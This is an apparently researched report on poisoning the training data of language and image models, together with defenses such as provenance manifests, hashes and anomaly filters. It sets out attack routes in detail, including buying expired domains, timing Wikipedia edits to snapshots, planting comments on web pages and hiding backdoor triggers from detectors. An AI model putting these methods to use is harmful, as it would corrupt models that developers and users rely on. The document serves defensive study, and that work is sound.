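The largest drop in accuracy was less than twice the share of poisoned data. Lu and colleagues had hoped for a drop far larger than that share, as seems possible in simpler settings, and they list this as a limitation. The attack also took 75 hours of computation for the convolutional network on MNIST, and an attacker who guessed the wrong kind of model could waste most of that computation. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two networks by only 0.12 and 0.27 points.

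When Lu and colleagues added as many label-flipped images as there were clean ones, the networks' accuracy on MNIST fell by at most 0.1 points. This is much better than the least-squares calculation suggests, since it predicts a near tie between clean and flipped labels at that level. Lu and colleagues mention earlier work that also found networks robust to massive label noise.

Two older attacks became weaker in tests as the training set grew, even though the poison rate stayed fixed at 3%. An attacker who adds poison in proportion to the dataset's growth can therefore still do less damage, at least with these methods.

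We can roughly estimate how much random text an attacker would need to degrade a language model. Suppose the attacker replaced a share ε of the words in a corpus with random ones, and the model learned the resulting mixture perfectly. The probability it gives the right next word would fall from p to about (1 − ε)p. The most likely word would usually stay the most likely, and perplexity on clean text would rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − ε). To raise perplexity by 11%, the attacker would have to replace 10% of the words, which is 100 billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion.

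Real training could go worse than this, because a model would use some of its limited capacity on the random text. Low-quality text also differs from random text in that its errors may not cancel out. If many documents repeat the same false claim in fluent prose, their errors all point the same way, as flipped labels do. At low rates, fluent poison need not damage general ability, as Hu and colleagues showed with backdoored agents. Recent experiments with language models have focused on fluent poison about a few chosen subjects.

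### When quality falls on one subject

An attacker needs less poisoned data if he chooses a narrower target, because only the clean examples about that target counteract it. If a subject makes up 0.002% of a corpus, he could falsify half of the training text about it by replacing 0.001% of the corpus.

The damage also becomes much harder to see in an average. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and 0.5% of them, or 50, are about the poisoned subject. If accuracy on that subject falls by 40 points, the overall score falls by

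0.005 × 40 = 0.2 points

Suppose a test of 10,000 questions includes 50 that an attack affects, and the model's correct answers on those 50 fall from 40 to 20. If its other answers stay the same, its overall score drops by only 0.2 percentage points. For a model that scores about 80%, drawing a different sample of 10,000 questions could easily change the result by more than that. Scoring the 50 questions separately would show a drop from 80% to 40%.

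In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a popular public dataset for language models, with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

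Some medical subjects are much more vulnerable to poisoning than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. If an attacker added false claims about a rarely mentioned drug, there would be little clean text to contradict them.

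Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, the check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, so about a fifth of the answers it flagged were fine. The check can work without anyone finding the poison, but it only covers subjects that have such a database.

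Nightshade applies a similar idea to image generators. Artists use it to alter their pictures slightly before posting them. People see almost no difference, but a model trained on the pictures learns the wrong visual features for the subject. A generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might draw something else when asked for a dog. The altered pictures compete mainly with clean pictures of dogs, which are a small fraction of the generator's training data.

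### A preference planted in pretraining

Some poison changes which of two answers a model favours without making it noticeably less capable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether attackers could do this through comments on ordinary web pages. It estimated that a small share of such comments would reach a training corpus, then measured the effect they would have on a model. The poison favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and gave reasons such as comfort or safety.

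The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data. To test for a preference, they took 20 new questions for each pair of rivals and compared two answers that were identical except for swapped names. A score of 50% means the model favours neither rival.

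Before fine-tuning, a poison rate of 0.1% shifted the preference by about 20 percentage points at every model size. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, it went from 52.5% to 71.5%. The last three columns of the table show what percentage of this shift remained after fine-tuning.

| Model size | Shift before, 0.1% poison | Shift after, 0.1% poison | Kept at 0.1% | Kept at 0.01% | Kept at 0.001% |
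|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% | 18% | 21% |

Graf and colleagues summarise the result as a drop from about 40% kept in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. That is right for the highest poison rate, but at the lower rates the largest model kept about a fifth. The absolute shifts left in the two largest models are all between 0.9 and 3.3 points, which are hard to measure with only 20 questions per pair. Concluding that fine-tuning makes large models safe from this attack would be risky, because the largest model here is tiny by current standards and the team tested only one fine-tuning recipe.

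The form of the poison affected how well it survived fine-tuning. Most of the tests used text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily find. When the researchers removed all the conversation markers, the poison worked almost as well before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept a shift of 9.0 points and the largest kept none. In the larger models, fine-tuning removed the effect of this version, the hardest to filter out, more completely than that of any other.

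The results before fine-tuning also suggest that this attack depends more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data. At 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At a tenth of that share, 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by a similar 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. This is not a clean test, because the models differ in size as well as in their data, but the result makes sense if ordinary web pages seldom include explicit claims that Citroen is better or worse than Renault. There would then be little clean text to counteract the poison, just as there is little clean text containing a backdoor's trigger.

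A developer who tests only the fine-tuned model could therefore miss a preference that is obvious in the base model. This matters if someone else fine-tunes the base model differently.

### Poisoning as protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that wants to poison AI training data in protest and hopes to make future models less useful. Some supporters want to flood the web with misleading AI-generated text, and others talk of uploading deliberately corrupted information. The article also includes artists who use Nightshade in this movement. It reports no measured effect on any commercial model and notes that AI companies filter and clean their data before training.

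It is difficult to degrade a large model's general performance. To make up 1% of a trillion tokens, protesters would need to get 10 million pages of 1,000 tokens each through the filters. If those pages were random words, perplexity would rise by only about 1%, based on the earlier calculation. Developers are also most likely to remove this kind of poison, sometimes by accident. Graf and colleagues found that when a language model rewrites web text to produce cleaner training data, gibberish disappears but about two-thirds of false or one-sided claims survive. Protesters would probably have more effect with fluent falsehoods about a narrow subject.

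The case for the protest is that companies take creative work without permission, and unreliable models might discourage them from doing so or from building ever larger models. The argument is strongest for artists who alter only their own pictures, since the harm falls mainly on whoever trains on them. It is less clear that altering the pictures protects the artists. Lu and colleagues describe related work on "unlearnable examples", in which a dataset's owner alters it before release so that models learn little from it. These methods often change the entire dataset, whereas an artist's pictures end up among many unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues also cite critics who say such methods give "a false sense of security".

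The main argument against the protest is collateral damage. TechRadar points out that models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The same thousand false documents would make up a far larger share of such a dataset than of a frontier model's corpus, so the protest could do the most harm to systems it was not aimed at. TechRadar also argues that adding misinformation worsens the unreliability that critics of AI complain about. People would also come across the false claims on the web, whether or not any model learned from them.

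## Recording where training data came from and who could change it

An attacker can poison a model only through data they can change. Developers therefore begin by listing each source of their training data, who can write to it, and when. This inventory also helps them judge which attack is realistic. As few as 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, so brief access to a small part of a source may be enough. General degradation requires poisoning a large share of the data, and few outsiders control that much.

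| Source | Who can change it | When | What the access allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, and anyone who can post comments | Before the crawler visits | Backdoors, or bias on a narrow subject |
| Public dataset published as a list of web addresses | Whoever owns the listed domains | Until the developer downloads the content | Backdoors, or errors on chosen inputs |
| Snapshot of a site that anyone can edit | Any editor | Shortly before the snapshot | Backdoors, or bias on a narrow subject |
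| Contractors' labels and answers | Each contractor, and anyone with a contractor's login | While the work is under way | Backdoors, including those that need wrong labels; degradation if one supplier provides much of the data |
| User feedback | Any user, including one with many accounts | Before every retraining | Backdoors; degradation if feedback is a large part of the data |
| Generated data | Whoever trained the generating model or wrote the documents it works from | Before or during generation | Bias that the generator passes on; backdoors if its output includes the trigger and payload |
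| Downloaded model | Its publisher, and anyone who can upload to the publisher's account | Before the download | A backdoor already in the parameters, with no poison in the developer's own data |
| The developer's stored copies | Staff, automated services and intruders with write access | Between collection and training | Either aim, since whole files can change |

The inventory should also record the size of each source and the largest share that any one contributor supplied. Someone who contributes 500 of 10,000 post-training examples controls 5% of them.

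### Expired domains

Some large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The attack is called split-view poisoning because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

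"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each by buying expired domains, for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could control 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset according to the paper's text, or 0.01% to 0.61% according to its table. Older datasets were usually easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M, another set of captioned images, was vulnerable on the day it came out. Its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting it, and by then $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of the images.

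These domains are useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and made few unrelated requests. Even with this strict rule, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

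The buyer of a domain cannot edit the captions, so he has to choose domains whose images already have useful ones. To see whether this was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. They tested two attacks, neither of which used a trigger. The first made the model give a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. The second made a safety filter treat a harmless image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

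### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use a snapshot of the whole site, and an edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the page stays in that snapshot even if volunteers later undo it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack in which someone makes a malicious edit just before the program copies the page.

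An attacker can predict when a Wikipedia snapshot will copy a given article. The English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the program copied the articles in a known order over most of a day. An article copied 5 hours and 20 minutes after the start of one snapshot would be copied at about the same point in the next. Predictions made this way were usually correct to within half an hour. The researchers also allowed for uncertainty about the earlier snapshot, and assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of the corrections in their data took longer than an hour.

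"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot used for training. Nobody is likely to poison that many, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. The figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. At that rate, about 3,850 edits would be enough to place 250 poisoned articles. Many smaller Wikipedias were easier targets, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages studied and a maximum of 25.3%. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. The researchers based these estimates on edit histories and made no edits themselves.

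### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, where an outsider can often leave a comment. Graf and colleagues developed HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how many such comments would end up in training data. It multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

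They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4%. In saved copies of such pages they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, each a question and answer of about 37 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Rules about things like length and repetition then passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so the overall chance is

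0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. If he looks for comment sections first, he has to post only about 6,300 comments.

Two other details make the attack harder than these figures suggest. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems let people post without an account. An attacker who relied on them alone would have to search more than 800,000 pages to place his 250 comments. The comments are also short. At 37 words each, 250 of them hold about 12,500 tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in earlier experiments. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need 8,400 comments in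 the final dataset.

Graf and colleagues did not post on real websites, so their estimate does not account for comments that moderators and spam filters would delete before a crawler arrived. It also reflects the filters of only one dataset. However, the attacker does not need much skill. Survival did not improve significantly when the researchers used a language model to revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters. The filters assess each page as a whole, so the wording of a single comment probably has little effect on whether it survives.

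Advertisements turned out to be a poor way to get text into training data. Ad networks let outsiders place content on thousands of sites, but the ads load separately from the page. Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the advertising code, most of the ads appeared inside frames whose text the crawler could not read, and none of the readable text came from advertisers.

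Graf and colleagues also measured how much poison survives when a language model rewrites web text before training. They inserted several kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What they looked for after rewriting | Documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
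| A repeated prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A biased comparison of two rivals | The biased claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore helps defend against backdoors triggered by a rare string, even if the developer doesn't know the string. It does little against poison that works through the meaning of the text. It also makes poison harder to trace, because the rewritten text no longer matches the original page. A developer who later distrusted a website could not find its content in the training data without a record of which page each paragraph came from.

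### Confirmed and alleged cases

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own copies of data. In one confirmed case, users corrupted Microsoft's deployed chatbot Tay through what it learned from them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

They also searched for an attack by looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, one domain fitted this pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found about 183 million changed images and nothing that looked malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. These searches do not rule out an attack, because they covered only a fraction of the changed domains in LAION-400M and left out CC3M domains with ten images or fewer. A careful attacker could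 have avoided the CC3M search by spreading images over many small domains.

The best-known allegation concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

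Those citations do not prove that anyone poisoned a model, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can cite pages they were not trained on. Asking the same questions with web search switched off can help distinguish retrieval from training. If the false claims disappear, retrieval is the likely cause, and the developer can block the websites without retraining the model. If the claims remain, the model probably learned them in training, though possibly from other sites or news reports that repeated them.

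Artists who use Nightshade are open about their intent, though the tool's effect on commercial models is unproven. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Spanish regional newspaper, says it is unclear whether these artists could be liable if a model they altered harmed someone else.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A useful provenance record lets a developer check that the data has not changed and find everything that came from a particular source. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends most of the following steps:

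1. Compute a cryptographic hash of every file when it first arrives, and record its source, the time of collection and the account or program that collected it.
2. List the files and their hashes in a manifest, and sign the manifest with a private key. Keep the key away from people who can edit the data.
3. Log every transformation, such as filtering or rewriting. Each entry should give the hashes of the input and output, the version of the code, and the person or service that ran it.
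4. Save the changed data as a new entry and keep the old version, so that nobody can alter the history without leaving a trace.
5. Record which manifest each model was trained on and which earlier model it was built from.

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter or pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Checking each download against its published hash defeats split-view poisoning, as long as the publisher computed the hashes before the attack. An attacker who buys a domain can replace an image, but the new image will have the wrong hash and the downloader will discard it.

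The signature protects the manifest itself. An intruder who can edit both the data and an unsigned manifest could replace an image and write in the new hash, and every check would pass. If the manifest is signed, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version without the private key. NSA and its partners advise developers to check the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.

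The hash also has to cover the image itself. LAION released a version of one dataset with hashes of the web addresses and captions, which offered no protection because the attack changes the images. Two older datasets of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, had image hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check them. After the researchers reported the problem, six datasets began including image hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the most widely used download tool.

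### Harmless changes and the cost of strict checks

Routine maintenance can change a file's hash just as an attack can. If a website compresses its pictures to save space, every hash changes even though the pictures look the same. Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M images from 2018 with a download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million originals, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict hash check would therefore have discarded about 62% of the available images, probably almost all of them harmless.

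A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed, so using one would keep more of the data. But an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

Treating a changed file as new data from an unknown supplier is safer. The developer can set it aside, check who owns the domain now, and run the same tests as on any other new file. A developer who is allowed to keep copies can avoid the problem by downloading everything once and training from the stored files. Later changes on the web then don't affect the training data, and the hashes only have to detect changes to the developer's own copies.

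A hash can only reveal changes made after someone computed it. If the attacker bought the domain before the publisher first visited, the manifest will contain the hash of the poisoned image. Wikipedia snapshots have the same weakness. Even if a developer verifies that a snapshot is exactly as Wikipedia released it, it may contain an edit that volunteers removed ten minutes after the snapshot was taken.

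### Making timed edits harder

The publisher of a snapshot can make the attacker's timing less predictable. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism on the English Wikipedia, so an edit made at a random point in that period would be live for about a tenth of it. The protected share is

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

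This assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring his edit from new accounts. He could also choose quiet articles, where mistakes stay up much longer than average.

The publisher can instead copy each article and wait before releasing the snapshot. Volunteers undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day and applying their corrections to the copy would leave about 10% of the vandalism in the snapshot. The publisher should accept corrections only from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the waiting period to remove accurate text.

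A developer who receives a finished snapshot can do something similar by checking each article's later edit history and removing text that editors deleted soon after the copy was made. Ordinary websites don't publish edit histories, so Graf and colleagues propose comparing crawls of the same page from different dates and treating new comments as higher risk. They also suggest extracting comments separately from the main text so that a developer can filter them more strictly or leave them out.

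### From a bad source to the affected models

Suppose a company learns in June that a gardening forum's domain was sold on 3 March. According to its records, the company collected 900 pages from the forum in January and 340 in April. The April pages are suspect, but the January pages predate the sale, and their hashes confirm that nobody has changed the stored copies since collection.

The transformation log shows that filters removed 50 of those pages. A language model rewrote the other 290, and the results went into files 17 and 52 of the April dataset. Searching the dataset for the forum's name might find nothing, because the rewritten text may not mention it. The log links each rewritten page to the hash of its original, so the company can find all 290 and then look up which models used the two files.

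| Model | Training data | Built from | Exposed to the suspect pages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January dataset | No earlier model | No |
| B | April dataset | No earlier model | Yes |
| C | Customer conversations | Model B | Yes, through model B |
| D | Customer conversations | Model A | No |

The company could easily overlook model C, because its own training data contains nothing from the forum and only the record of its parent model shows the exposure. Any model trained on text that B or C generated also belongs on the list.

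Exposure shows only that an attack was possible. The new owner may have bought the domain for a legitimate purpose. But the company now has 290 pages to inspect instead of a whole dataset, and it can use model A as a reference when it tests the others. If someone had already hacked the forum in January, the company would have to widen the search to those pages and to models A and D. Tracing a fault in a model back to an unknown source is harder and requires other methods.

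### What a valid record leaves open

A complete record with valid signatures shows who supplied an example and whether it has changed since, but not whether the supplier was honest. A contractor who deliberately writes 50 poisoned answers can sign them with his own key, and every later signature check will confirm that they are what he delivered. If the poisoning is discovered, the developer can use the record to find everything else the contractor supplied.

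Content credentials also cannot show on their own whether content is true, as NSA and its partners point out. They are cryptographically protected metadata that travel with a picture or other file and can show who made it, with what tool, and how people edited it. A developer can use them to detect a false claim about a picture's origin. Most old web pages have no credentials, so a developer who accepted only files with them would lose most of the web.

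A manifest also depends on the developer's word. Someone who buys a model may want evidence that the listed data produced it and that the developer left nothing out. Researchers have proposed proofs of training data for this purpose. In one approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the order of the training data. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. An exact match may be impossible because different computers round numbers differently. The verifier therefore has to allow a small margin, and a small amount of unlisted data might go unnoticed within it. The verifier also needs access to the data and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the developer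 used, not whether that data was poisoned.

For crawled web pages, Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But the rule removes accurate information that appears in only one place, and it works badly against a network that publishes the same claim on hundreds of its own websites. A developer who relies on agreement therefore has to check that the sites have different owners.

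### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced non-binding joint guidance in May 2025 and encouraged defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The agencies ask buyers to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that these contain no data known to be compromised. The value of a certificate depends on the supplier's checks, since a supplier who never looked for poison can truthfully say he knows of none. The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot examine it properly.

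Their suggestion of adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison now looks weaker than it did. This can help against degradation but does little against a simple backdoor.

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these practices for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products. According to Segre, Article 10 requires data governance that includes verifying where the data came from and how it was collected. Article 15(5), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, names poisoning and requires security measures that include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. The wording leaves developers to decide which measures suit their system, and it does not mention hashes or manifests.

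These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to publish detailed rules for compliance.

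Some developers may be able to meet the security requirement by complying with another law. According to the preamble of the European Union's amendment, a product that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A developer relying on this should check that the declaration covers training data, because a product can be well protected against intruders after release and still contain a backdoor from its training.

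## Testing the data for anomalies before training

Data from a supplier who was dishonest from the start can still have a valid provenance record, so developers also test the data itself. The tests that take the least compute don't require training a model on the suspect data. Each one scores a document or a whole batch by how unusual it is and flags scores beyond a threshold. Developers can set the threshold by running the test on trusted data and choosing an acceptable false positive rate. To measure recall, they have to add their own poison and measure what fraction of it the test finds, and the result applies only to that kind of poison.

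### How much a flag tells

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, an attacker has poisoned 250 of them, and a test has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test flags

0.9 × 250 = 225 poisoned documents

0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000 clean documents

About one flagged document in 445 is poisoned, compared with one in 400,000 across the whole corpus, but a flag is still almost no evidence of an attack. The total number of flags is also poor evidence, because a clean corpus of the same size would produce about 100,000 too, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 300 in either direction, which is more than the poison adds. Spending one minute on each flagged document would take about 1,670 hours.

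The test is more useful if the developer deletes everything it flags without trying to work out which documents are poisoned. This costs 0.1% of the corpus and leaves 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. An attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents instead, and 250 will get through. In general he has to plant

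documents needed / (1 − recall)

To get 250 documents past a detector, an attacker must plant 500 if the detector's recall is 50%, and 25,000 if it is 99%. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300 to plant ten times as many documents.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few, which may not hold for other payloads or larger models. In fine-tuning, where about 30 poisoned examples can be enough, leaving 25 would be risky. The calculation also assumes that deleting 0.1% of the corpus does no harm, which may be wrong if most of the false positives are in one dialect or on one subject.

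The most doubtful assumption is that every poisoned document has the same 90% chance of being caught. An attacker who can run the same test will try documents on it first and submit only the ones that pass. The test's recall on those documents is zero, however well it performed on other attackers' documents.

### Duplicates and rare phrases

An attacker who pastes the same text into many places leaves near-duplicates. To find them, a developer can break each document into short overlapping phrases, say of five words, and compute for each pair

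similarity = phrases in both documents / phrases in either document

Two documents that share 80 of their 100 distinct phrases score 0.8. A reasonable way to choose the threshold is to read pairs at different scores and see where they stop being copies. Deleting all but one copy takes little compute and is effective against a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents, because it reduces 250 copies to one.

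A duplicate filter misses poisoned examples that differ from one another. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* points out that an attacker who repeats a few poisoned points can get past such a filter by adding a little random noise to each copy. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, each poisoned document began with a random excerpt from a clean document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so any two had almost nothing in common except the trigger.

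A phrase count can still find the trigger. In labelled data, the developer can look for words that appear too often with one label. *BITE* (2022) defines the score as

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Here f is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of those examples with the label in question, and p₀ is the share of all examples with that label. Suppose half of all messages are labelled legitimate, and "tamarind" appears in 40 messages, all with that label. Then p is 1, p₀ is 0.5, and z is 6.3. A word with no connection to the label would almost never score that high by chance. But many ordinary words, such as "invoice" or "winner" in a spam filter, are connected to the label and can score much higher.

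He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, tested this score on four text datasets in which 20% of the training examples were poisoned. They deleted examples containing words whose scores were at least 18 standard deviations from the average. When the trigger was a few rare words, this removed all the poisoned examples and at most 3.6% of the clean ones. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, it also removed all the poisoned examples, but on one dataset it removed 24.6% of the clean ones too.

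The results were less reliable when the trigger was a sentence structure. The test missed about 1% of the poison or less on three datasets, but 25.9% on a set of news articles. Adding a similar score for grammatical patterns reduced this to 7.2%, but also removed 32.1% of the clean articles. The backdoor still worked on 99.5% of triggered inputs, because the remaining poison was more than 1,500 examples.

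A threshold of 18 standard deviations is also too high for small attacks. If the scores of ordinary words had a standard deviation of 1, a word that always appears with one label, as "tamarind" does, would have to be in 324 messages to reach the threshold. The smallest attack He and colleagues tried poisoned 1% of a dataset of 67,349 examples, which is over 600. Detecting backdoors that need only a few dozen examples would require a lower threshold, and the developer would then have to sort through many innocent words. An attacker can also compute the score, and could spread the trigger over several common words so that none stands out.

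Pretraining text has no labels, so the developer has to compare how often a phrase appears with how often it appeared in older text. A made-up trigger would jump from zero to 250 occurrences, but so would the name of a new product. The surrounding text can help distinguish them. People write many different things about a product, so a phrase that is always followed by gibberish is suspicious.

### Perplexity

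Perplexity, which is high when a text surprises a language model, can also be used to screen training data. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The developer can use an existing public model, which has not been trained on the suspect data. Thresholds should differ by type of text, because code, poetry and lists of names can all surprise a model that finds news articles easy to predict. One method is to score trusted documents of each type and flag new ones that score higher than 99.9% of them.

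A perplexity test is good at finding long stretches of gibberish, but averaging over a whole document can hide a short one. If a document of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 15, replacing 10 of them with a trigger made of random tokens, each of which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, raises the perplexity only to about 16.4. Scoring the document in short windows and keeping the highest score would expose the trigger, but it would also flag more serial numbers and misspelt names.

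Fluent poison is much harder to find by perplexity. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) ranked a sentiment classifier's training examples, 50 of them poisoned, by perplexity. A reviewer who checked the top 622, about 9% of the data, would have found 18 of the 50, compared with 4 or 5 in a random sample of the same size. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used a closely related score, the loss of a model not fine-tuned on the suspect data. Removing half of the poison with this score required discarding 22.4% of the training set.

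Newer attacks are better at evading perplexity filters. The poisoned samples in *PoisonedParrot* (2025), which make a model reproduce copyrighted text, overlapped so much with clean samples in perplexity that any threshold removing most of the poison would also have removed most of the clean samples. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8 and benign ones 14.1, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would remove benign answers first. Flagging unusually low perplexity instead might catch this poison, but it would also catch much of the legitimate text that language models write.

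There is less evidence about pretraining corpora. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2025), on indirect poisoning, tested two filters on the poison. A public quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. The other filter measured perplexity, which averaged 8.6 on the poison, but this is hard to interpret without scores for clean text under the same model. The poison was not designed to look natural, so the classifier's result shows only that it can catch undisguised poison.

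### Distance from the centre of a class

To measure distance, the developer first turns each example into a list of numbers, such as how often each word appears in an email. Averaging the lists for all the spam gives the centre of that class, and averaging those for legitimate mail gives the other. If μ is the centre of the class that an example x belongs to according to its label, its score is the straight-line distance

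‖x − μ‖

The test catches extreme examples, but a trigger word barely changes an email's score. If an email is at a distance of 15, adding "tamarind" once changes one count by 1 and increases the distance to √(15² + 1), or about 15.03.

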